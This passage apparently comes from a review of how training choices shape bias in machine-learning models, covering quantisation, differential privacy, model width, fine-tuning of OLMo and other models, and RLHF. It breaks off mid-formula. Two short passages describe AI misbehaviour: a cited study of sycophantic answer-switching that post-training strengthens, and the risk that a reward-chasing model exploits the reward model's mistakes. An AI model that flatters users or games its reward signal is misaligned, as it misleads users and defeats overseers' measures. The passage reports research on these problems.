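Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, seem to contradict the result about early stopping. In their theory, very short training causes almost no amplification, and longer training increases it in models with more adjustable weights than examples. However, they use a different definition:

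Amplification = error gap with one shared model / error gap with a separate model for each group

A value above 1 means that training one model for everybody widens the gap. This can happen even if the groups are the same size and the data contain no shortcut, as long as the groups differ in other ways, such as how their features relate to the outcome. The two results don't really conflict, because the theory covers simplified linear models, whereas Hall and colleagues gave their networks a shortcut.

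Training one model on both groups can also narrow the gap in error rates between them. Subramonian and colleagues gave the wrong label to 5% of red digits and 25% of green digits, then compared separate models for each colour with a single shared model. The separate models had a large error gap because the green model learned from much worse labels. The shared model had similar error rates for both colours because what it learned from the red digits also applied to the green ones.

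### Do larger models hurt small groups?

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA photos, giving each combination of hair colour and sex equal weight in the loss (*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, 2020). The narrowest network had an error of 25.6% on the group where it did worst. The widest networks fitted every training picture and made fewer errors on average, but their worst-group error was above 60%. On the Waterbirds dataset, worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data.

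A simulation with 3,000 examples helps explain this. The shortcut gives the right answer for 2,700 of them and the wrong one for the other 300, the minority. The real cue is equally useful for both groups, but it is so noisy that even the best rule based on it would misclassify about 480 examples (16%). A small model can't memorise all the exceptions, and because the loss gives the minority extra weight, it does better with the real cue. A large model can memorise them, and if it uses the shortcut it has only 300 to memorise instead of about 480. It then fits all the minority examples in training but gets new ones wrong.

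If half of the examples contradicted the shortcut, it would leave 1,500 exceptions, and larger models did better on the worst group in that case. Sagawa and colleagues also found that discarding most of the majority's examples improved large models. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data performed about as well, on average and on the worst group, as a small model trained on all of it.

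Later experiments are more favourable to large models. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that under ordinary training, which minimises average loss, increasing model size usually left worst-group error the same or reduced it, especially when the model was pretrained. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Sagawa and colleagues also found that small models trained this way did badly on the worst group, so they had no advantage over larger ones. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that larger models generally help when developers combine them with suitable pretraining and balanced classes, though they can still do harm.

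### Random seeds and equally accurate models

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing the seed can change which people a model misclassifies without changing its accuracy. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, networks trained to tell cats from dogs classified some photographs differently only because their seeds differed.

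Suppose two training runs produce models that each make 70 mistakes on 1,000 test applicants. The first model rejects 10 of group B's 50 reliable borrowers. The second rejects 20 of them but approves 10 fewer people who would default. Both models are 93% accurate, but B's true positive rate is 80% with the first and 60% with the second.

Comparing single runs can therefore mislead. Suppose the gap between groups varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of four points, and it falls by eight points after a developer changes the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so a fall of eight could easily be chance. With ten runs of each version, the difference between the averages would have a standard deviation of only 1.8 points. Hall and colleagues averaged 20 models in most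 of their comparisons, and 50 when they tracked amplification during training, partly because models with similar accuracy often differ on measures of bias.

Developers can also take advantage of this variation by training many models, keeping those whose accuracy is close to the best, and using the one with the smallest disparity. Hall and colleagues similarly recommend measuring both amplification and accuracy on held-out data when choosing a model's size, regularisation and training schedule. They note that this requires data on people's group membership, which many developers don't have or would rather not collect.

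When a developer chooses the model with the smallest measured gap, that measurement will usually understate the model's true gap. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 20 points, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of five points. The smallest measured gap would typically be about 11 points, but the chosen model's gap for new applicants would still be 20. The developer needs to measure the chosen model again on a fresh test set, and should check each group's true positive rate in case the gap shrank because the better-off group's rate fell rather than because the other group's rate rose.

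Switching between nearly equally good models may not gain much, since it could change only a few decisions in Watson-Daniels and colleagues' hospital data. Applications with noisier outcomes or more flexible models could offer more choice.

### Training with differential privacy

Models can memorise details about the people in their training data. Differential privacy limits this by guaranteeing that adding or removing one person's record would hardly change the probability of any particular trained model. The usual method alters SGD as follows:

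1. For each example in a batch, calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss on that example.
2. If the gradient's length (its norm) exceeds a limit, shrink it to the limit. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the gradients, then add random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Use the result to adjust the weights.

If each example's gradient norm is limited to 1, a typical example with a norm of 1 keeps all its influence, but an unusual example with a norm of 5 keeps only a fifth. Examples that the model fits badly tend to have larger gradients, and they may come disproportionately from a small group that differs from the majority.

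Suppose a batch contains 95 people from group A, each with a gradient norm of 1, and five from group B, each with a norm of 5. For simplicity, assume that all gradients within a group point in the same direction and that the noise has a standard deviation of four times the clipping limit.

| Training | A's total pull | B's total pull | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 | 25 | 0 |
| Private, limit of 1 | 95 | 5 | 4 |
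| Private, limit of 5 | 95 | 25 | 20 |

Clipping at 1 reduces B's share of the total pull from 21% to 5% and leaves B's pull at only 1.25 times the noise. Raising the limit to 5 restores B's share, but the noise also grows fivefold, so B's pull is still 1.25 times the noise. A's pull falls from about 24 times the noise to less than five times. The higher limit would therefore make training more even mostly by making it harder to learn about A.

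Setting a higher limit only for B doesn't avoid this, because the noise has to hide the largest contribution any one person could make. Larger batches help more, because doubling the batch doubles both groups' pulls without changing the noise in each step. But each person's data is then used in more steps, which weakens the privacy guarantee unless the developer trains for fewer steps or adds some noise back. Collecting more records from B strengthens B's pull without weakening the guarantee.

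According to Hooker, differential privacy and the length of training can affect accuracy for under-represented groups. How much accuracy a group loses also depends on how much its data differ from the majority's, since a small group with similar data would benefit from what the model learns about everyone else.

### Pruning, quantisation and distillation

Developers can compress a trained model by pruning it, which removes some of its weights. They can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs, or quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a limited set of values.

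Storing each of a model's weights in four bits allows at most 16 values. In a common version, the steps are one-seventh of the largest weight in a block. If that weight is 0.7, the steps are 0.1, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3 and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. With eight bits, the steps are only about 0.0055. The rounding rule doesn't use group membership, but it slightly changes the probability of every answer, which is enough to reverse a decision between two nearly equal options.

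In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) applied three quantisation methods to four language models and tested the models on 13 benchmarks. The table shows one method's results for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models that changed most. The figures are percentages or scores multiplied by 100.

| Bits per weight | General knowledge (MMLU) | Stereotyped answers (BBQ) | Preference for stereotyped sentences | Toxic text | Gap between men and women |
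|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1 | 3.8 | 73.4 | 88.9 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 62.0 | 5.7 | 73.3 | 88.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 64.8 | 7.0 | 72.9 | 76.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 66.7 | 52.4 | 9.9 |

The BBQ benchmark uses questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, and measures how far the model's guesses lean towards stereotypes. This lean more than tripled after compression to three bits, but stayed at 2.2 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

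The compressed models' preference for stereotyped sentences moved the other way, towards the neutral value of 50. Marcuzzi and colleagues interpret this as greater uncertainty rather than less bias, because the models assigned lower probabilities to both stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences.

Under strong compression, toxicity fell sharply in a test that prompts models for toxic text about a group, but differences in toxicity between groups changed little. The compressed models were also worse at following instructions, so toxicity may have fallen partly because they were less able to do what the prompts asked.

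The last column shows the difference in how often the model predicted a high income for men and for women. This difference has no clear trend, and with another method it was 13.8 at eight bits and 0.2 at four. The benchmark has only 200 prompts, and Marcuzzi and colleagues ran each test once. They conclude that, across all the benchmarks, quantisation slightly increases stereotyping and unfairness in generated text, especially under strong compression.

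Other forms of compression have had different effects. In the studies Marcuzzi and colleagues review, distillation reduced toxicity and bias but also somewhat lowered performance, and one kind of pruning tended to reduce bias. These results mostly concern stereotypes and toxicity, so they don't rule out the harm Suresh and Guttag describe, in which pruned models lose more accuracy on examples with rare attributes.

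Compression can change many of a model's answers without changing its average bias. Suppose a model gives biased answers to 400 of 1,000 questions. If compression corrects 100 of them but makes 100 other answers biased, the total is still 400, although one answer in five has changed.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found this pattern by comparing 5.1 million answers from ten models and 50 quantised versions of them. On one benchmark of conversations, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall score. That figure may be too high, because another language model judged which answers were harmful, and it overreported changes in bias on some of the benchmarks. But 13–14% of answers also switched on two multiple-choice benchmarks that didn't use this judge.

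On most datasets, 10–20% of the answers with high uncertainty changed, compared with less than 2% of those with low uncertainty. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Using eight bits significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias scores, compared with 9–13% for the four-bit methods.

Quantisation affected some groups much more than others. Hua and colleagues report that biased answers about short people fell by 14.1% in one case, while those about men rose by 18.6% in another. They describe this as a difference within one model, but the figures come from two different Qwen models. Averaged across the quantised versions of the larger model, biased answers fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. These are also extreme results from a large number of comparisons, so they show how much a group's results can shift, not what a developer should expect.

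Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, try to reduce bias during quantisation. GPTQ, a widely used method, adjusts the remaining weights as it rounds each one, so that each layer's output stays close to the original. Fair-GPTQ uses pairs of sentences that differ in whether they express a stereotype, and minimises:

Change in output for sentence 1 + change in output for sentence 2 + α × difference between the two new outputs

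All three terms are squared. A larger α makes the compressed model treat the two sentences more alike, even if the original model did not. The table gives accuracy on UnQover, a set of questions for which the correct answer is always "unknown". The last column gives the difference in accuracy between Fair-GPTQ and GPTQ on HellaSwag, a test of general language ability.

| Model | Original | GPTQ, 4 bits | Fair-GPTQ, 4 bits | Change on HellaSwag |
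|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.3-7B | 24.9% | 27.6% | 26.7% | −1.6 points |
| OPT-6.7B | 34.6% | 32.1% | 36.3% | −3.4 points |
| Qwen-3-8B | 66.7% | 70.1% | 77.8% | −2.5 points |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.1% | 14.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B-Instruct | 35.6% | 33.3% | 58.9% | −1.7 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 71.7% | 73.6% | −1.1 points |

Fair-GPTQ improved on GPTQ in five of the six models, and in four it also beat the uncompressed model. The gains are hard to control. In Mistral-v0.3-7B-Instruct, raising α from 0.1 to 0.25 increased UnQover accuracy to 75.5%, but raising α to 0.5 reduced accuracy to 39.5%.

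A model could score well on UnQover by answering "unknown" to everything, so Proskurina and colleagues also tested OPT-6.7B on BBQ questions whose text contains the answer. Bias fell for nationality, gender and religion but rose for disability and race, so a developer would need to check each group separately.

Developers can change a disparity without changing the model's weights. Diffusion models generate pictures by gradually removing noise, and a procedure called a sampler carries out the steps. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept the trained models fixed and found that changing the sampler's settings could amplify or reduce the bias in the pictures. Developers usually choose these settings for speed and picture quality.

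### Is bias only a data problem?

Researchers have argued for years about whether algorithmic choices can shift results between groups when the data stay the same. In June 2020 the argument became so bitter that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Twitter. In 2022 he co-wrote an ImageNet study in which weight decay, which changes neither the images nor their labels, failed to help many classes.

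There is a good case for blaming the data for differences in results between groups. Hall and colleagues found no amplification when the data contained no link between group and class, and Sagawa and colleagues' large models stopped harming the worst group when the groups were the same size. If developers could remove every misleading pattern from the data, many of the choices described here would matter much less. But *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* points out that perfectly balanced data are often unavailable, because databases reflect inequalities in society.

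The same data also produced a worst-group error of either 25.6% or more than 60%, depending on the network's width. The data contained the shortcut, and the width determined how much harm it did. Quantisation is an even clearer example, because rounding can reverse a model's answers without further training data.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models acquire biases absent from their training data. Its example is that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because a large model's training data is hard to search in full for the source of a preference, and several stages of training could have contributed.

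Hooker gives a practical reason to look beyond the data, arguing that changing a model's design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. For example, storing a model's weights in eight bits instead of four requires more memory but no new data.

*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical analysis of the dispute, separates the question of where bias arises from the question of who is responsible for it. A hospital that downloads a compressed language model had no control over the original training data. But if it chose the four-bit version over the eight-bit one, it could have tested both on its own patients' records first.

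## What does fine-tuning do to the biases of a pretrained model?

Fine-tuning can leave a bias from pretraining in place, add a new one or narrow a disparity, and one round of fine-tuning can do all three for different groups. Many developers fine-tune a pretrained model because this takes far less data than training one from scratch. For example, a hospital that downloads a language model will often fine-tune it before use, perhaps on its own letters to patients.

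### How old associations survive

When a language model learns from example answers in supervised fine-tuning, the loss on one example adds up over the tokens of the answer:

Loss = −Σ log P(next token | prompt and answer so far)

Fine-tuning uses nearly the same formula as pretraining. The main difference is that the weights start from their pretrained values, so associations that the new examples don't contradict can stay as they were.

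Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, show why with a linear classifier. Each fine-tuning example changes the weights by:

Change in weights = −η × (prediction − label) × x

Here *x* is the list of the example's features and *η* is the learning rate. If a feature is zero in every example, its weight never changes.

Suppose a pretrained model judges whether a face is old by adding one point for wrinkles and two points for looking male. A company fine-tunes it on photographs of women only, half of them young and half old. The "looks male" feature is zero in all of these photographs, so fine-tuning can change the points for wrinkles but not the points for looking male. The new model could classify every woman correctly and still label young men as old.

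Fine-tuning a linear model with 1,000 features on 200 examples can change it in at most 200 independent directions. Pretraining still determines how the model responds in the other 800 or more. This division is less clear in deep networks, because fine-tuning can also change the features.

### Planting a bias and looking for it afterwards

To test this in deep networks, Salman and colleagues added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs and pretrained a classifier on the result. They then fine-tuned it on other image collections that contained no yellow squares. Adding the square to a test picture turned correct answers into wrong ones more often in these models than in models pretrained on the unaltered photographs. The effect was weaker when fine-tuning updated every weight than when it retrained only the last layer.

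Salman and colleagues ran a similar test with CelebA faces. The pretraining set contained too many old men and young women, so the model linked age with sex. They then fine-tuned it on equal numbers of young and old women. The fine-tuned model still tended to label men as old and women as young, whether they had updated only the last layer or the whole network.

Adding men to the fine-tuning data, with both sexes balanced by age, did not remove the bias when only the last layer could change. In the yellow-square experiment, putting the square on fine-tuning pictures of every class equally often removed the planted bias when all the weights could change, but not when most were frozen. Fine-tuning data that break the link between a misleading cue and the label therefore protect better against bias than data that merely lack the cue.

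A pretrained model's biases can survive fine-tuning even if nobody planted them deliberately. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and classifiers trained on it respond strongly to yellow circles. They still did after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with no tennis-ball class, while models trained only on CIFAR-10 did not.

### How much new data it takes

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They pretrained one network to tell men from women and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. They then fine-tuned each on 1,024 CelebA photographs to detect 11 other attributes, updating all the weights. They measured bias as the difference between women's and men's false positive rates, meaning how often the model detected an attribute, such as bags under the eyes, in people who didn't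 have it.

The gendered network produced a larger gap than any of the others for four of the 11 attributes. Fine-tuned models were more likely to inherit the bias when the attribute was strongly linked to sex in the fine-tuning data, and when it was harder to recognise than sex. More fine-tuning data also reduced the inherited bias. The choice of pretrained network stopped mattering at about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags.

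A developer with only 1,000 photographs can still change the mix of people in them. Wang and Russakovsky varied the share of women among the faces with eyebags in the fine-tuning set while keeping the size of the set fixed. In the test data, that share stayed at 20%. The next table shows the results for a network pretrained with MoCo, a popular method that needs no labels.

| Women's share of fine-tuning faces with eyebags | AUC | Gap in false positive rates |
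|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

The cheaper alternative was to reweight the existing photographs. Weighting them to imitate a 30% share narrowed the gap from 45 points to 34, and weighting them to imitate a 40% share narrowed it to 17, with an AUC of 0.86.

The same table, read from the bottom up, shows how much bias fine-tuning data can add. Going from a 40% share to a 20% share adds 41 points to the gap, with the same pretrained network and the same number of photographs. A developer who collected a representative sample of eyebags would have introduced all 41 points.

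Small changes to the fine-tuning data also helped with under-represented images. A network pretrained on ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from richer countries, was fine-tuned on 128 photographs, a tenth of them from the more varied Dollar Street collection. It recognised 8.4% of household objects in Dollar Street, while a network with more geographically diverse pretraining recognised 13.1%. Raising Dollar Street's share of the fine-tuning data to a fifth, or about 13 more of its photographs, brought the ImageNet network to 21.7%. The diverse network did not get the extra photographs in this comparison, so the result does not show that pretraining is unimportant.

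Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the link between age and sex survived fine-tuning of the whole network on photographs of women. The content of the data seems to matter at least as much. Photographs of women with eyebags provide counterexamples to the old association, but photographs only of women contain no information about men.

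### Occupations in OLMo

Tracing a bias through a language model is harder because few developers release both their training data and their intermediate checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI releases both for its OLMo models. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal et al., 2024) used the first generation of these models to trace bias across 220 occupations from the pretraining text to the finished model.

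One study took up to 100,000 documents per occupation from Dolma, the dataset used to pretrain OLMo 7B, and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The study then generated more than three million texts about the same occupations with three versions of OLMo 7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

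The stereotype score is the average distance from an even split between male and female texts. An occupation with 85% male or 85% female texts scores 0.35.

| | Dolma | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
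| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The base model amplified the imbalance in its data. Fine-tuning lowered the average score, but partly by replacing a male skew with a female one. Healthcare support went from almost balanced to one of the most lopsided sectors because the tuned models wrote about women much more often. Jobs traditionally held by men still had comparatively few women, so fine-tuning changed the overall number of women more than it changed which jobs they did.

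The fine-tuning data explain some of this. In the supervised examples, 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male, which is more balanced than in Dolma. But a mostly male dataset can't easily explain why the tuned models over-represented women. The preference data may explain this better. The male skew was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones, and preference training pushes a model towards whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues did not retrain the model on altered pairs to test this. They also had to give the base model unfinished sentences and the tuned models questions, so the difference in prompts may account for some of the change after pretraining.

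### Four checkpoints of OLMo 3

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, repeated the analysis on OLMo 3 7B, a newer model with one more training stage. They compared four checkpoints: the base model, and the model after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning.

Each checkpoint generated short narratives about fictional workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university education. Repeated sampling at four randomness settings produced 19,200 narratives. Half came from prompts that stated the worker's gender, and half from prompts that left the gender to the model. For the latter, a second language model inferred the gender from names, pronouns and other clues. This method was correct for 90.5% of the narratives where the gender was known.

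The next table compares each stage with the base model. The odds come from prompts that didn't specify gender. Variety measures, in standard deviations, how much the narratives differed from each other in content when the prompt specified gender.

| Checkpoint after | Odds of a female character (95% interval) | Change in variety, men | Change in variety, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 times (1.72–3.11) | +0.99 | +0.27 |
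| Preference training | 2.77 times (1.65–4.65) | +0.69 | +0.03 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 times (2.14–4.62) | +0.84 | +0.13 |

All three odds figures are relative to the base model, so they don't multiply together. Most of the increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning. The intervals for the three stages overlap widely, and the later rises could be chance.

Fine-tuning roughly tripled the odds that a character was female, but differences between jobs remained. Suppose a base model portrays 90% of nurses, 50% of scientists and 2% of carpenters as women. If fine-tuning multiplies the odds by 3.14 for every job, the shares become 97%, 76% and 6%. OLMo 3's results followed this pattern, and across the checkpoints, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as they were for an artist.

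Whether this counts as more or less bias depends on the comparison. The base model already treated workers as women more often than American labour statistics would suggest, except in the most male-dominated jobs, and the gap widened after fine-tuning. Thaler and colleagues' older base model leaned towards men. Pretraining on web text can produce different biases before fine-tuning, even within one family of models.

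When the prompt stated the gender, fine-tuning changed how the model wrote about men and women in ways that a count of female characters would have missed. The base model's narratives about women were slightly more varied than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. After supervised fine-tuning, the narratives about men were more varied, by about 0.50 standard deviations. The later stages left that difference almost unchanged, and their effects on variety for women were too small to distinguish from zero. Supervised fine-tuning also made the narratives less positive, by 1.35 standard deviations for men and 0.89 for women.

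Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the 2.1 million examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Female words such as "she" and "mother" appeared 7.7% more often than male ones. If the model had copied that ratio, the odds of a female character would have risen by a factor of about 1.08, not 2.31. Mentions of the 15 occupations in the same data were mostly male, which should have made female characters less likely.

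Something other than word counts must therefore be responsible. One possible cause is the prompt, because the base model continued an unfinished passage while the tuned checkpoints followed an instruction. This difference affects every comparison with the base model. It can't explain differences among the three tuned checkpoints, but their intervals overlap, so those differences may not be real.

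### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Comparing checkpoints shows when a bias changes, but not whether different fine-tuning data would have had the same effect. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this by swapping the fine-tuning data between two models. Most of the 32 biases it studied were cognitive, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", but they also included stereotyping and favouring one's own group.

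An earlier paper, *Instructed to Bias* (2023), found stronger cognitive biases in models trained to follow instructions, but did not determine where those biases came from. One test in the new experiment measures how much a conclusion's believability sways a model's judgement of whether an argument is valid, on a scale from −1 to 1. The two pretrained models, T5 and OLMo, both scored close to zero. After fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32.

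If the fine-tuning data had caused this, swapping the datasets should have swapped the results. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times, using different random seeds. Most versions of T5 stayed positive and most versions of OLMo stayed negative, whichever dataset was used.

To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's bias scores as a point in space and measured how well the models separated into groups. They used the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. The score was 0.104 when models were grouped by pretraining, 0.028 when grouped by fine-tuning data, and 0.014 when grouped at random. Pretraining clearly mattered more than fine-tuning data, but 0.104 is still a weak separation, so most of the variation had other sources.

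T5 and OLMo also differ in size and design, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences from the effects of their pretraining text. But the pattern also held in other people's fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are much more similar to each other. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that developers should try to reduce such biases during pretraining.

The pretrained models barely showed the belief bias, however, and it became noticeable only after fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports something similar for models that change their answer because of an irrelevant cue in the prompt, such as the user's opinion. Base models almost never did this, but they already contained a faint internal pattern associated with it, which post-training made three to five times as strong. Pretraining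 can therefore shape a bias that appears only after fine-tuning, and a developer who tested only the base model would see little sign of it.

### Equal decisions and unequal internals

Conversely, a model's decisions can look fair while its internal calculations still separate the groups. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave language models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was common among Black or white Americans. The models approved both groups at the same rates.

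Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. In Gemma 3, Google's open model, the average difference between the two groups grew from zero at the start to about 1,200 near the final layer. The model still encoded the information about race that the names carried.

To test whether this information could affect a decision, they added the average difference, multiplied by up to 40, back into the hidden states for individual applications. In the middle layers, this reversed nearly all decisions of some kinds. In Gemma 3, pushing white applicants' hidden states towards the Black average had much more effect than pushing the other way. The opposite was true in Qwen2.5.

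A difference multiplied by 40 is far larger than any real name would produce, so these reversals don't predict what would happen to ordinary applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann also tested only instruction-tuned models. Without the pretrained versions, we can't tell whether fine-tuning suppressed a bias in the models' decisions or there was none to suppress. The experiment does show that equal approval rates can coexist with internal differences that could matter after a change to the prompt or further training.

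### Fine-tuning that narrows a gap

Fine-tuning can reduce a disparity even when that isn't its main purpose. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to predict how people would answer questions in survey experiments. Its dataset contains 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 Americans, along with each person's age, sex, race and other characteristics. The paper fine-tunes LLaMA3-8B on 170 experiments and tests it on 40 others.

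Fine-tuning reduced the difference in prediction error between the best- and worst-predicted demographic groups by 10.6%, with error measured as the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers. This is a counterexample to the idea that fine-tuning only hides old biases, since the model became better at predicting real people's answers in experiments it had never seen.

However, the gap between groups shrank proportionally less than the average error, which fell by 28.5%. Suppose the error was 0.20 for the best-predicted group and 0.24 for the worst. Changes of this size would reduce the average error from 0.22 to about 0.157 and the difference from 0.04 to about 0.036, so the difference would rise from 18% to 23% of the average error. Every group could still be better off, but the worst-predicted group would have gained proportionally less than the best-predicted one.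 The model's accuracy on individual answers also fell slightly, from 70.3% to 69.1%, because matching the spread of a group's opinions is a different task from guessing one person's.

Training aimed directly at bias can produce larger changes. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) collected loaded questions such as "Who is more intelligent, men or women?" and reworded them in six ways, for instance by presenting them as academic curiosity or swapping the order of the groups. Models that declined to take sides on the original question often gave a biased answer to a reworded one.

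They then fine-tuned models on both versions, mixed with ordinary questions and answers so the models would keep their general abilities. Safe answers rose from 54.7% to over 88.9%. The same six kinds of rewording appeared in training and testing, so a new kind might still lead to unsafe answers. A model can also learn to refuse such comparisons without changing how it ranks job applicants, and Salimian and colleagues measured only the refusals.

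### Updating all the weights or only a few

Updating every weight in a large language model takes a great deal of memory, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each original weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction:

New weights = W + B × A

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as *W*.

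Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts how fine-tuning can change a model's weights, so it might fit the majority first and small groups poorly, as can happen with pruning and private training. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on hate speech detection, face classification and other tasks, and found no consistent pattern of LoRA being less fair. With one image model, LoRA did worse on Black faces when classifying age, but the difference disappeared with a stronger pretrained model. Changing the rank had little effect on fairness.

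This is compatible with the finding that biases survive better when most layers are frozen, because LoRA can change the features the model uses by adding corrections inside the network, whereas retraining the last layer can only combine the old features differently. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) also found that shifts in a model's internal representations of groups were related to changes in its measured bias under both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

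Ding and colleagues warn that some apparent disparities come from the test itself. When asked to choose between labelled answers, seven-billion-parameter models often strongly preferred a particular label, regardless of the answer it stood for. Reordering the options or replacing the labels with emojis did not solve the problem.

Methods that change even less of the model are not necessarily safer. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four popular chat models on ordinary, cleaned-up conversations, producing 235 versions. Some were trained with LoRA or with IA3, which rescales signals inside the network. Others were trained with prompt tuning or P-tuning, which leave the network unchanged and learn a string of numbers to place before the user's text. These prompt-based methods lowered accuracy on BBQ, the benchmark of questions about stereotypes,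 more often than LoRA and IA3 did, although the data contained nothing designed to cause this.

The starting model also mattered. Llama 3's results were fairly stable, while Mistral's varied most. This may be because Mistral's developers had described no safety training for it, but four models are too few to be sure. Overall scores often hid larger changes for particular groups, especially in questions about sexual orientation and nationality.

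Taraghi and colleagues then fine-tuned 96 more models on programming exercises, which have almost nothing to do with social groups. These models generally scored lower on fairness than the originals. In matched comparisons, the programming data lowered scores about as much as the conversations did. Further training of any kind may disturb what a model learned in its earlier post-training, so a developer who only wants a better programming assistant still has reason to repeat the fairness tests after fine-tuning.

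## How does training on human preferences favour some groups' views and speech?

In preference training, raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They don't have to write good answers themselves, which supervised fine-tuning requires. The model learns to write the kind of answer raters pick, so its behaviour depends on who the raters are, what they notice and how developers combine their choices.

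### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually follows supervised fine-tuning and has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and raters compare them.
2. Developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers that raters preferred.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores.

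The second step normally uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a rater prefers X to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_X − r_Y))

Here *r* is an answer's score, or reward. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives X an 88% chance. Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If 70% of raters prefer X, the best fit is:

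r_X − r_Y = log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

In the third step, a model that only chased high scores could drift into strange text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

Goal = average reward − β × average of log(P_new / P_start)

P_new and P_start are the probabilities the trained model and the starting model assign to an answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both averages are over the answers the trained model generates.

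Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It treats β × log(P_new / P_start) as an answer's reward, puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula, and adjusts the language model until the formula fits the raters' choices. With unlimited data and perfect training, DPO and RLHF produce the same model, so switching between them doesn't fix a problem that comes from the comparisons.

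### How a minority's answer disappears

When a prompt has only two possible answers, the model that best meets the goal follows a simple rule:

Odds of X after training = odds of X before × e^((r_X − r_Y) / β)

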